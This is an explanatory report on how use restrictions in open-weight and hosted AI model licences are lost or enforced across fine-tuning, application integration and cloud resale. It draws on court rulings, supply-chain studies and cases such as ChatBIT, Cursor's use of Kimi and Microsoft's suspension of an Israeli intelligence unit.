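RAIL licences are common despite these problems. McDuff and colleagues looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and found that nearly 650,000 had a licence. About 12% of those had behavioural-use restrictions, counting licences such as Meta's for Llama, and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences.

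### Vague terms and extra work

In 2023, the lawyer Kate Downing published one of the fullest criticisms of RAIL licences. She argued that the restrictions were too vague, that it was unclear who would judge whether a use was harmful, and that the licences put a heavy burden on companies that build products from the licensed models.

The clauses partly support the first criticism. McDuff and colleagues run an online tool that generates RAIL licences from a menu. One optional clause forbids use "in connection with any activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm". Read literally, this could cover a route planner, since driving carries that risk. A compulsory clause forbids use for law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. It would clearly cover tracking protesters, but it could also stop a charity from using a model to translate a refugee's asylum application.

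An integrator has to decide what such a clause means before it ships a product, without waiting for a court to rule on it. If it uses several models with different lists of restrictions, it must somehow make its customers obey all of them. Many companies would choose something else, as Debian did in response to the JSON licence.

Kyle Mitchell, another lawyer who writes about software licences, asks in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023) whether AI developers want to fight abuse or "just not feel bad about enabling it". A developer with the second aim would have little reason to look for violations, which fits the lack of lawsuits.

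The RAIL paper's main reply to the charge of confusion is standardisation. The RAIL tool puts the same ten clauses in every licence, including bans on use for law enforcement and for "weaponry or warfare", and offers fifteen optional ones. In its first fourteen months people used it to create 308 licences, excluding obvious tests. Only 16% of these added the optional ban on military surveillance, while 25% added one on deceiving people. The paper suggests that users left out the clauses on physical harm because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing any.

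Some of the clauses are also more precise than the critics suggest. The compulsory clause on medical advice, for example, allows systems with the necessary accreditation and, under certain conditions, research and supervised use. The paper reports substantial overlap in wording between different developers' licences, and IEEE 2840 now provides a technical standard for them. Shared wording would let lawyers learn what a clause means once and apply that knowledge to many models. But it would not settle who judges harm, or narrow a broad ban on law-enforcement use.

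Standard wording also doesn't reveal who is breaking the rules. McDuff and colleagues concede that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking", and their paper is mainly a call to build some. Code scanners can often detect whether a product includes a licensed component, but they are less useful for finding out what customers do with the product.

The paper suggests several partial solutions. Public forums could collect complaints about suspected violations. Developers could build a fingerprint into a model to recognise it inside someone else's product, or a watermark into its outputs. In the worked chain, a fingerprint might prove that the integrator used the model if the integrator denied it. A watermark would help only if the reports on the organisers left the agency. The paper also mentions training a model to perform badly at forbidden tasks. That would depend less on detection,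 though people with the weights may be able to undo the training.

Some developers have dropped use restrictions. DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions but then released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which has none. Stable Diffusion's developers switched to an open-source licence and later back again. McDuff and colleagues think such changes show developers struggling with uncertainty about untested clauses.

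### Can a contractor act under someone else's licence?

The closest court rulings concern limits on commercial use. Great Minds, a nonprofit, publishes a mathematics course called Eureka Math and lets anyone copy it free for non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons licence. Schools paid FedEx shops to print it. Great Minds demanded royalties from FedEx, which profited from the printing, and sued for copyright infringement in 2016 when FedEx refused.

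The Second Circuit ruled for FedEx in *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc.* (2018), holding that a licensee may hire someone to help it do what the licence allows unless the licence clearly says otherwise. Great Minds had argued that FedEx became a licensee itself because the licence automatically offered its terms to every recipient. The court answered that each teacher who handled the material would then also be a separate licensee, which nobody could have intended. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result under California law in *Great Minds v. Office Depot, Inc.* (2019).

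The shops were not liable because the schools' purpose was allowed. Both shops accepted that their copying would have broken the licence if they had been licensees themselves, and in the Ninth Circuit case nobody disputed that this would also have infringed copyright. The cases offer AI developers some encouragement, because a public licence that nobody signs can limit the purpose for which people copy a work, and a contractor's protection depends on what its client is allowed to do. If a licence allowed copying a model for any purpose except surveillance, a company hired by a police force to install the model for surveillance could not rely on the force's licence.

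The Second Circuit noted that FedEx sold the schools a copying service rather than ready-made copies. An integrator that builds a product and offers it to many customers looks more like a seller of copies, so it would normally need its own licence and, under a RAIL licence, have to pass on the ban.

Developers can also forbid the use of contractors outright. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Creative Interpretations of a Creative Commons License* suggested that Great Minds could write a licence barring schools from using outside printers, but Great Minds would then have had to enforce it against schools, the intended users of its course. An AI developer that barred contractors would similarly inconvenience every hospital or charity that pays someone else to run its computers.

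### Can a recipient delete the ban?

A second group of rulings concerns someone who removed a restriction from a licence. Neo4j makes database software. It released one version under the full text of the Affero GPL, a copyleft licence, and added the Commons Clause, which forbids selling the software. But under the Affero GPL, if a program comes with a "further restriction", the recipient "may remove that term". John Mark Suhy, whose company PureThink had been a Neo4j partner, removed the clause and offered the software as free and open source. Neo4j sued in 2018.

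The federal trial court in California sided with Neo4j. As the Open Source Initiative's *User beware* explains, the court read the licence as stopping licensees, but not the original owner, from adding restrictions. It thought any other reading would interfere with Neo4j's right to license its own work on the terms it chose.

In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction that stopped Suhy from calling the altered version free and open source. It agreed that recipients could remove only restrictions that another licensee had added. Mitchell (2022) pointed out that the decision was marked as unpublished and not a precedent, though many people took it for a final ruling. *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink* (Kühn, 2022) added that appeal courts give trial judges a lot of leeway over preliminary injunctions.

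Kühn, who helped write the Affero GPL, also thinks the courts misread it. The drafters included the right to remove restrictions because copyright owners kept adding their own, such as bans on commercial use, to the older GPL. That history is good evidence of what the drafters meant but weaker evidence of what Neo4j meant. Neo4j plainly wanted its extra clause to count, although it chose to publish a text under which recipients could delete it.

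The trial court ordered PureThink to pay $597,000 in July 2024, and the defendants appealed. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) argues that the right to remove restrictions covers even restrictions that the original owner added. The Free Software Foundation filed its own brief in March 2025. Accounts from mid-2026 record no decision on the appeal, so the trial court's reading stands for now but does not bind other courts.

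An AI developer can avoid the problem by not adding its ban to a licence that lets people remove added restrictions. Even Kühn accepts that Neo4j could have written a new licence with any terms it liked, including ones he considers immoral. RAIL licences take this approach and don't give people an equivalent right to remove restrictions.

The trial court also held that PureThink had broken the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by removing the Commons Clause. The Act forbids people from removing information about terms of use attached to a work when they know, or should know, that doing so will help or hide infringement. A claim under the Act doesn't require a contract, so a developer could bring one against a reseller that deleted a surveillance ban from a model's files before passing them to the police.

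The developer would still have to connect the deletion to a copyright infringement, such as distributing copies without the required terms. The claim would therefore be strongest against the reseller, and would apply to the agency only if the agency had knowingly taken part.

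## Do use restrictions stay attached to open-weight models?

A RAIL licence requires anyone who passes a model on to pass on its restrictions too, and Meta's licence for its Llama models has a similar rule. Several research teams have found that people mostly don't follow such rules. By the time a model reaches a finished application, its restrictions have nearly always disappeared from the paperwork. Their absence doesn't cancel them in law, but it makes them much harder to enforce against someone who never saw them.

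### From one model to the next

People often download an open-weight model, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), and upload the result to Hugging Face, where others can do the same. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these family trees in data on 1.86 million models. The licence changed in 15% of the 320,065 links between a parent model and its child.

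Laufer and colleagues put the twenty most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. The first eight, including Llama's, several RAIL licences and the one for Google's Gemma models, all restricted use in some way. The very permissive MIT licence came ninth. Gemma's terms require distributors to give every recipient a copy of them, yet when a Gemma model's child changed licence, it most often went to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no use restrictions. The researchers suspect that the pressure to be open outweighs the fear of being sued.

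Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, ran automatic checks on 908,449 models with a known parent or child and flagged 55% of them. Most of these had a missing licence label or one that didn't match other information about the model. The more relevant figure here is 13.2%, the share that had dropped restrictive terms from an ancestor model.

People lose the licence terms in different ways depending on what they do to the model. Among adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour, 57% had no licence label, compared with 4% of their parent models. People who fine-tuned a model were the most likely to replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one, doing so in 8% of cases. Han and colleagues suggest that developers who have put money and data into fine-tuning come to think of the result as their own.

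### From model to application

Far more restrictions disappear at the next step, when a programmer builds a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for projects that used any of 9,112 popular models. They kept only projects whose code ran a model rather than just mentioning it in a comment, then compared the licences of the remaining 136,375 projects with those of the models. Among the projects using models with an AI-specific licence, the kind that usually restricts use, only 0.4% kept a licence of that kind.

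The same group's *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains from a training dataset to a model to an application. In the 87,639 chains where every step had a recognisable licence, applications kept a model's AI-specific licence 4.2% of the time. For example, 321 applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model, had a known licence, and 314 of them had dropped StarCoder's use-restricting licence.

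The later figure is ten times the earlier one, but the samples differ. The 2026 study could include only models whose makers had declared their training data, which is true of just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face. Both figures are very low, though, and copyleft licences were kept much more often in both studies. In the later one, applications kept them 39% of the time. Programmers have had decades to get used to copyleft, and ordinary compliance software checks for it.

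### What a lost notice means

These studies compare labels, so they can't show that anyone used a model for surveillance or weapons. Most of the 314 StarCoder applications probably just help people write code.

Some of these projects may not have broken a licence. The 2025 audit identified models by looking for code that loads them by name, and such code often downloads the weights from the model's own page when it runs. A programmer who publishes only that code has not distributed the model and may put any licence on the code. The audit also found permissive licences on 81.5% of projects that used proprietary models through an online service, which doesn't involve distributing the model. The 0.4% is therefore better evidence that users don't see the restrictions than that 99.6% of programmers broke the rules.

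The rate of conflict also depends on which compatibility rules are applied. Jewitt and colleagues counted a conflict in 35.5% of links between models and projects in 2025, mostly because projects with permissive licences used models with AI-specific ones. When they applied a European Commission compatibility tool to the same data, the rate was 3.2%, because the tool doesn't cover AI-specific licences.

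A missing notice is also weak evidence that someone wanted to escape a ban. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined models under permissive licences, which require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice. About 96% of the models lacked the full licence text. Even when a model had both the text and the notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. People lose notices even when they have nothing to gain from it, so carelessness probably explains much of the loss of restrictions too.

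There is some evidence that licence incompatibility is not much more common than the existing licence labels indicate. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, trained software to predict a model's missing licence from its configuration file and tags. With these predictions, they could trace more than twice as many licence histories, but the share of incompatible patterns rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%.

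### A relabelled model, step by step

Suppose the developer in the worked chain publishes its model under a licence that bans surveillance and requires distributors to include the licence. A programmer accepts the terms, downloads the model and fine-tunes it to pick out names, places and dates in messy text. The programmer then uploads the new version under Apache 2.0 without the original licence. Han and colleagues found people doing this with versions of Llama 3. This breaks the programmer's contract with the developer, which can sue if it can identify the person behind the username.

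An integrator finds the new version, sees the Apache label and builds the model into software that analyses social media posts. It has promised the developer nothing, but it has fewer rights than it thinks, because the programmer couldn't grant the developer's rights. The Apache licence covers at most what the programmer added. If there is copyright in the weights, which is doubtful, the integrator is copying them without permission, even if its customers only analyse restaurant reviews.

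A police agency then installs the software and uses it to list the protest organisers' contacts. The product contains no notice of a ban. The programmer's label has not legally removed the developer's restriction, but the developer now has very little legal recourse against the agency. Because the agency never saw the terms, it hasn't agreed to them and can't have knowingly induced a breach, which leaves only a possible copyright claim. Even if that claim succeeds, a US court can reduce statutory damages to as little as $200 per work if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. A proper copyright notice on the copy would usually have ruled out that defence.

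The developer's best move is to write to everyone in the chain. Once the integrator has read the letter, it can no longer say it didn't know. Hugging Face might also take down the relabelled version, which would stop new downloads from that page. Neither step would affect the copy the agency has already installed, unless the integrator can disable it remotely.

In this chain, the integrator could have discovered the ban itself if the programmer's page named the original model. Bans are harder to discover when people merge several models into one. Han and colleagues describe a Llama-based model that lists three parents but has nineteen ancestors, one of which has terms that forbid commercial use.

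The programmer could have prevented this by including a paragraph on the model's licence terms. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a research paper that used several open-weight models, lists their licences in a short appendix and warns that anyone who distributes a model derived from Llama or Gemma must follow the original terms, including the use restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues calculated in 2025 that choosing a different licence would have resolved 86% of the licence conflicts they found in applications.

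A developer can also make people accept the terms before they download, as Meta does on Llama's official pages. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends this, or a separate contract, to anyone who needs a restriction to hold. Requiring acceptance gives the developer better evidence that people who download the model from that page agreed to the terms, but it doesn't help against someone who gets a copy from another page.

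### A permissive licence with a separate policy

Sometimes the developer causes the problem by publishing a model under a permissive licence and listing forbidden uses somewhere else. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21% had a usage policy mentioned on the model's page or in its licence. Another 19% were Alibaba's Qwen models, mostly under Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but neither the models' pages nor their licences mentioned it.

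Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad, irrevocable permission to copy, change and distribute the work. It sets conditions for passing the work on, such as including the licence and marking changed files, but does not require people to obey a policy on the developer's website. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence leaves no room for use restrictions and will often override a policy that tries to add them.

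A user who clicked to accept both the licence and the policy might be bound by both, because people can promise in a separate contract not to do something that a licence allows. But Apache 2.0 also lets that user give the model to anyone else under Apache 2.0 alone, and the recipient then gets full permission without accepting the policy. A policy of this kind can therefore bind only people who accepted it, and anyone who wants to avoid it can download a copy from somebody else.

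A developer that chose Apache 2.0 itself is in a much worse position than the developer in the relabelling example, which could at least object that the programmer had no right to offer its model under that licence.

Chae and colleagues propose a modified version of Apache 2.0 that includes the usage policy. This would remove the contradiction, but it would no longer be an open-source licence, and people could still strip it from the model. Partly for that reason, they also want websites such as Hugging Face to show the restrictions at download, collect reports of misuse and remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

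### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known breach of an open-weight model's restrictions was discovered because the users described their work in a paper. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early Llama model on military data. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. There was no confirmation that the army had put it into service.

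Meta's policy banned military use and espionage, and the company said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It doesn't seem to have taken legal action. A lawsuit would probably have achieved little, because the researchers already had the weights and a Chinese court was unlikely to stop China's military from using them. Meta also played down the harm, arguing that one outdated American model hardly mattered given what China was spending on AI.

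A few days later Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. The ban on military use stayed in the published policy, with an exception for customers Meta approved of. In practice the ban mainly restrained companies that cared about complying with Meta's terms, and the Chinese army had no reason to comply.

### Cursor and Kimi

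In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A developer found out within hours by intercepting traffic from Cursor's software, which contained the Kimi model's name. According to VentureBeat, Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 too. One of Cursor's founders admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was a mistake.

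Kimi K2.5's licence does not ban harmful uses, so Cursor had no such ban to break. It is the MIT licence with an added requirement that products above a certain size prominently display the model's name. In the original Kimi K2 licence, the threshold was 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor, then valued at $29.3 billion, might not have met the display requirement.

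Moonshot, however, congratulated Cursor. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". That agreement may have replaced the public licence's terms, in which case there was no breach. An outsider who sees a model used without the notice its licence requires can't tell whether the user has broken the licence or negotiated a different one.

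The case suggests that a breach of a surveillance ban would be hard to detect. A missing name is about the easiest breach to spot, since anyone can look at the screen, but the underlying model was revealed only through an apparent oversight by Cursor's engineers. If Cursor had been selling to the police, the intercepted name would have identified the model but not what officers were doing with it.

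Cursor may now stop using Chinese models for reasons unrelated to licences. It told two US House committees that it would explore phasing them out because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*).

### What current models forbid

The licences of many leading open-weight models do not ban military or surveillance use, so there is no such ban to stay attached.

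| Model | Main licence | Ban on military or surveillance use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 (Meta, 2025) | Meta's own | Yes, the licence includes a policy that bans military use |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence; Alibaba has a separate usage policy |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Apache 2.0 | None; a short policy tells users to obey the law |
| Gemma 4 (Google, 2026) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence; earlier versions had binding use restrictions |
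| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, 2026) | Modified MIT | None |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | Moonshot's own | Apparently none |

OpenAI bans customers from using its hosted models to develop weapons, but it left that ban out of the terms for gpt-oss. It may have judged that a ban it couldn't enforce would deter only careful companies.

Moonshot has made its terms stricter, but only to protect its income. The Kimi K3 licence requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The newsletter Interconnected notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models is above this threshold.

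A developer that wanted to ban surveillance could borrow this idea by requiring every large hosting company to sign a contract containing the ban, instead of relying on a notice that people lose. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes and need a lot of expensive hardware, so most users will rent the model from a host. Some are already several steps from Moonshot. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported, for example, that Microsoft's cloud customers can use K3 through Fireworks. The contract would give the developer a company to hold responsible and a service that could be cut off, but it would not stop a government with enough machines to run the weights itself.

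## What do cloud resellers and integrators pass on, and who can cut off access?

A model that runs on a cloud company's servers can be switched off for a particular customer. Contracts determine who may do that and for which breaches, and their terms vary between clouds and sometimes between models on the same cloud.

### Who sells the model

AWS names a seller for each model it offers on Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude, so an integrator that uses Claude there has a contract with Anthropic as well as with AWS. The integrator and its users must follow Anthropic's usage policy. The integrator must also answer reasonable requests to verify its identity and use, and may not resell Claude without approval. Anthropic may suspend the integrator if it reasonably believes that the integrator or any of its users is breaking the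 policy.

In the worked example, the developer still has a contract with the integrator even though a cloud company sits between them. The police agency still makes no promises to the developer, but the developer can suspend the integrator's access because of what the police do.

Cohere, a Canadian developer that also sells its models on Bedrock, is stricter about users. It treats a user's breach as the customer's. The customer must report the breach to Cohere immediately and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include cutting off that user.

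AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models. The extra terms for these models are mostly links to their open licences, which don't ban harmful uses, so only AWS's own rules restrict what customers do with them. AWS forbids customers from using any model it provides for "unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification", or letting others do so.

AWS bans only "unlawful" tracking, so its ban is much weaker than Anthropic's, which depends on whether the person tracked has consented. If the police have legal authority to track the protest organisers without their consent, they break Anthropic's policy but probably not AWS's. The integrator could end the breach by switching its product from Claude to Qwen on Bedrock, even if the police carried on as before.

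Google hosts Claude on much the same basis as AWS. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the cloud company runs the model, and the customer must follow both the cloud company's policies and Anthropic's.

Google also sells its cloud through resellers, and whether it has a contract with the final customer depends on the deal. Under Google's *Conditions spécifiques des Services*, the French version of its service terms, an authorised reseller takes the customer's place and assumes most of the customer's duties. Google uses a different agreement for American public bodies that buy through a reseller, under which it supplies the service to them on Google's own terms.

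Microsoft's arrangements vary by model. Customers who choose Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's model catalogue, accept Anthropic's terms. Microsoft sells some other models itself but names the developer as a third-party beneficiary with the right to enforce extra terms. Customers who use Meta's Llama models under this arrangement agree not to use them, or let others use them, for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

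Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, has the most thorough terms of this kind. A customer that builds the company's models into an application must bind the application's end users to terms at least as protective as Black Forest Labs' own. If the customer learns that a user is breaking those terms, or Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects it, the customer must cut the user off immediately. An integrator could not satisfy this duty by binding only its reseller, because the duty covers everyone who uses the application. Mistral's models also come with extra terms, but Microsoft doesn't name Mistral as a beneficiary, and the terms don't mention surveillance or weapons.

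Claude is also available in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs, where Anthropic's terms no longer apply directly. Until January 2026, organisations that wanted Claude in Copilot had to accept Anthropic's commercial terms. Microsoft then made Anthropic its subcontractor and put this use of Claude under Microsoft's own terms. A company that turns on Claude in Copilot now agrees only to Microsoft's terms, though Anthropic still claims that its policy covers the end users of products that contain Claude.

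| Model and service | Whose usage policy governs | Who monitors use | Who may suspend the customer | Is the developer party to the customer's contract? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic's and AWS's | AWS | AWS or Anthropic | Yes |
| Cohere's models on Bedrock | Cohere's and AWS's | AWS; the customer must report its users' breaches | AWS; Cohere can tell the customer to cut off a user | Yes |
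| Qwen on Bedrock | AWS's | AWS | AWS | No |
| Claude on Google's cloud | Anthropic's and Google's | Google | Google or Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic's | Anthropic | Anthropic or Microsoft | Yes |
| Claude in Copilot | Microsoft's | Microsoft | Microsoft | No |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft's | Microsoft | Microsoft | No |
| Llama or Grok sold by Microsoft | Microsoft's, plus terms from Meta or xAI | Microsoft | Microsoft | No, but it may enforce its terms |

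In every row, "the customer" is whoever holds the cloud account. If an integrator holds it, the integrator's own customers may be bound by much less.

### The Pentagon and Azure OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including weapons development and "military and warfare". In March 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023 through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

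According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and said it was subject to Microsoft's terms of service. The spokesperson didn't say when the Pentagon got access, but noted that the service wasn't approved for top secret work until 2025.

Nobody has published what the Pentagon did in these experiments, which could have been as harmless as summarising manuals. If Microsoft is right about the terms, the details would not affect OpenAI's legal position much. The Pentagon was Microsoft's customer and had promised to follow Microsoft's rules. OpenAI's ban could have bound the Pentagon only if Microsoft had included it in its own customer terms or the Pentagon had separately accepted OpenAI's policy.

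Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, an early version of its rules, limited access to business customers and partners that had registered and received approval. It also required meaningful human oversight where appropriate.

Microsoft was looking for military uses at the time. In October 2023 it suggested to defence officials that OpenAI's image generator could help train battlefield command software, according to presentation slides The Intercept published in April 2024. OpenAI said it had played no part in the presentation.

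Gizmodo called the arrangement a workaround in its headline, which is fair if OpenAI's ban was meant to keep its technology away from armed forces. But Microsoft had its own licence to sell OpenAI's models, and there is no evidence that it broke that licence. The people most likely to be misled were outsiders who read OpenAI's policy and assumed it covered everyone using OpenAI's models.

OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024 but kept its ban on weapons. In August 2024 Microsoft and the software company Palantir announced a partnership to supply AI services, including GPT-4, to US defence and intelligence agencies on classified networks. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) pointed out that such partnerships could hide OpenAI's role, because public records list the partner as the main contractor.

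The two companies' rules still differ. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services has no specific ban on military use or weapons, but it forbids any use that "can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Read literally, that would rule out almost every weapon, but Microsoft decides what counts as a violation. The code is much more specific about surveillance. It bans persistent tracking of a person without valid consent, and facial recognition by or for state and local police in the United States. The police in the worked chain would therefore probably break Microsoft's rules as well as OpenAI's.

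Microsoft's terms for Llama show that a developer's ban on military use can reach customers through Azure. Whether a cloud company includes such a ban in its terms depends mainly on what the developer negotiates with it.

### What integrators tell their customers

Some integrators pass on restrictions by linking to model developers' policies. IPsoft, which sells AI software for customer service, refers users of its AI features to the usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, among others, and adds restrictions of its own. The links may be enough to make the policies part of IPsoft's contract. But the customer has to comply with several long documents that the developers can change, and may not know which one applies to a given answer.

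Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), another integrator's list, refers customers to Microsoft's policies when Optro gets OpenAI's models through Azure, but to OpenAI's policy for a testing feature that uses OpenAI directly. The same use of an OpenAI model could therefore be prohibited in one part of the product and allowed in another.

A developer could reduce the confusion by requiring integrators to state its most important bans in their customer contracts. A sentence that forbids tracking people without their consent is easier to follow than a link, and the integrator can't later argue that its customer couldn't have found the ban.

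### What the developer can see

On Bedrock, the model's developer sees very little because AWS does not share the traffic it keeps. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS staff can read only the traffic that automated checks flag, and until the end of 2026 AWS exempts eligible customers from retention. For OpenAI's hosted models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, for further automated checks, and eligible customers can ask AWS to keep none.

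An earlier version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* stated without exception that its technology gave it no access to customers' content on Amazon's or Google's cloud. Under the current version, Anthropic may keep and review prompts and answers for certain models that it designates, even on those clouds. AWS states that it shares nothing, which suggests that Anthropic is not currently using this right on Bedrock.

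A developer can investigate without reading prompts. Under older terms for Claude on Bedrock, AWS notified Anthropic if a customer submitted harmful content, but did not share the content. A developer with the right to ask customers how they use the model could start an investigation from such a notification. The customer might lie, but it would risk suspension by the company asking.

Anthropic sees more in Foundry, where it runs the models itself. When Claude runs on Microsoft's servers, flagged content stays there for Anthropic to review, while scores from Anthropic's safety systems go to Anthropic's servers, according to the company's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft also gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and volume of use. But for sensitive work, Microsoft offers an option under which Anthropic keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request.

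Azure OpenAI customers with highly confidential data can likewise apply to Microsoft to stop it storing their prompts for human review. Such options are reasonable, since a hospital shouldn't have to show patients' records to a software company. But police forces and armies also handle confidential data, so some of the customers most likely to break a surveillance or weapons ban have a good case for not being monitored.

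OpenAI can't see the individual users behind an integrator's account, so it asks integrators to attach a coded identifier for each end user to their requests. OpenAI can then connect suspicious prompts from the same person and block that person without suspending the whole integrator. This depends on the integrator's cooperation, and the identifier doesn't reveal who the user is.

In the worked chain, the developer might notice that a user identified only by a code repeatedly asked for lists of names and meeting places, and could ask the integrator who the user was. The integrator might know only that the account belonged to its reseller, so the developer should require the integrator to find out who the final customers are.

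### Cutting off access without a court

Suspension is far quicker than a lawsuit like the one against Vizio. Google's standard cloud terms let it suspend a customer that doesn't correct a policy breach within 24 hours of being told to. AWS's general terms give customers two business days to remove content that breaks its rules, and less in urgent cases. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock set no minimum notice period for a suspension.

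Suspension also requires no proof of loss and no agreement from the end user, as long as the contract with the account holder allows suspension for what end users do.

Cutting off an integrator also affects its other customers. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. The cutoff wasn't over a forbidden use, but it shows the effect on customers: Windsurf's free users lost Claude, and its paying users faced limits. Windsurf still had some access through other companies that hosted the model. A developer that suspends an integrator over surveillance would therefore have to make sure that the integrator couldn't buy the same model from a cloud company.

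### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's best-known use of this power was against part of the Israeli military. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. By then, employees had been protesting against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military for months, and Microsoft had announced in May that a review found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

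After the August report, Microsoft hired outside lawyers for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry of defence's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

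Microsoft had not read the unit's files, because it had promised its customers privacy. It relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails. Smith credited The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get. Microsoft needed that reporting even though the unit was a direct customer that stored its data on Microsoft's own machines. A developer several contracts away from an end user would usually know less.

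The cut-off was also limited. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and other military customers kept their services. Microsoft had stopped its involvement in the surveillance, but the unit still had its recordings. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

### Project Nimbus

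Google and Amazon may not have the same power over their Israeli government customers. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli state. In October 2025 the same three news organisations reported, based on leaked government documents, that the contract barred both companies from suspending or restricting Israeli state users, even those who broke the companies' terms of service. Israeli officials had apparently expected that employees or shareholders might press the companies to withdraw.

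The reports also described a secret signal for cases in which a foreign court ordered a company to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel. The company would make a payment whose amount matched the foreign country's telephone code. Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligations.

Google has said that Nimbus customers must follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. That can be true even if the reports are accurate, because a ministry could breach Google's policy without Google having the right to suspend it. Google could then ask the ministry to stop, or cut it off anyway and risk financial penalties and a claim for breach of contract.

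If a developer's model reached an Israeli ministry through such a cloud contract, the cloud company might have promised the ministry uninterrupted service while also promising the developer that it would act on breaches. A developer should therefore check whether its reseller has given up the right to suspend important customers. The developer can also keep its own right to withdraw the model, though using that right might force the reseller to break its promise to the ministry.

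### People who resell access without permission

Some users reach a model through a reseller that the developer never approved. Anthropic forbids reselling or relaying access to Claude through unauthorised means, including services that send other people's requests through a consumer subscription. Such a reseller is unlikely to pass on the usage policy, and its customers' requests appear to the developer as heavy use by one subscriber.

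Developers usually respond by closing accounts. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported complaints in February from people who had lost Claude subscriptions costing $200 a month. An Anthropic employee replied that owning several accounts was allowed, and that the company was targeting people who resold tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure use. One user claimed to have only built an app to track usage. Outsiders can't easily tell whether closing that account was a mistake, but a company that looks for unusual traffic will sometimes catch heavy users who are not resellers.

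Closing accounts does not always cut off access either. Also in February 2026, Anthropic described unauthorised resellers that supplied Chinese AI companies with access to Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another could replace it.

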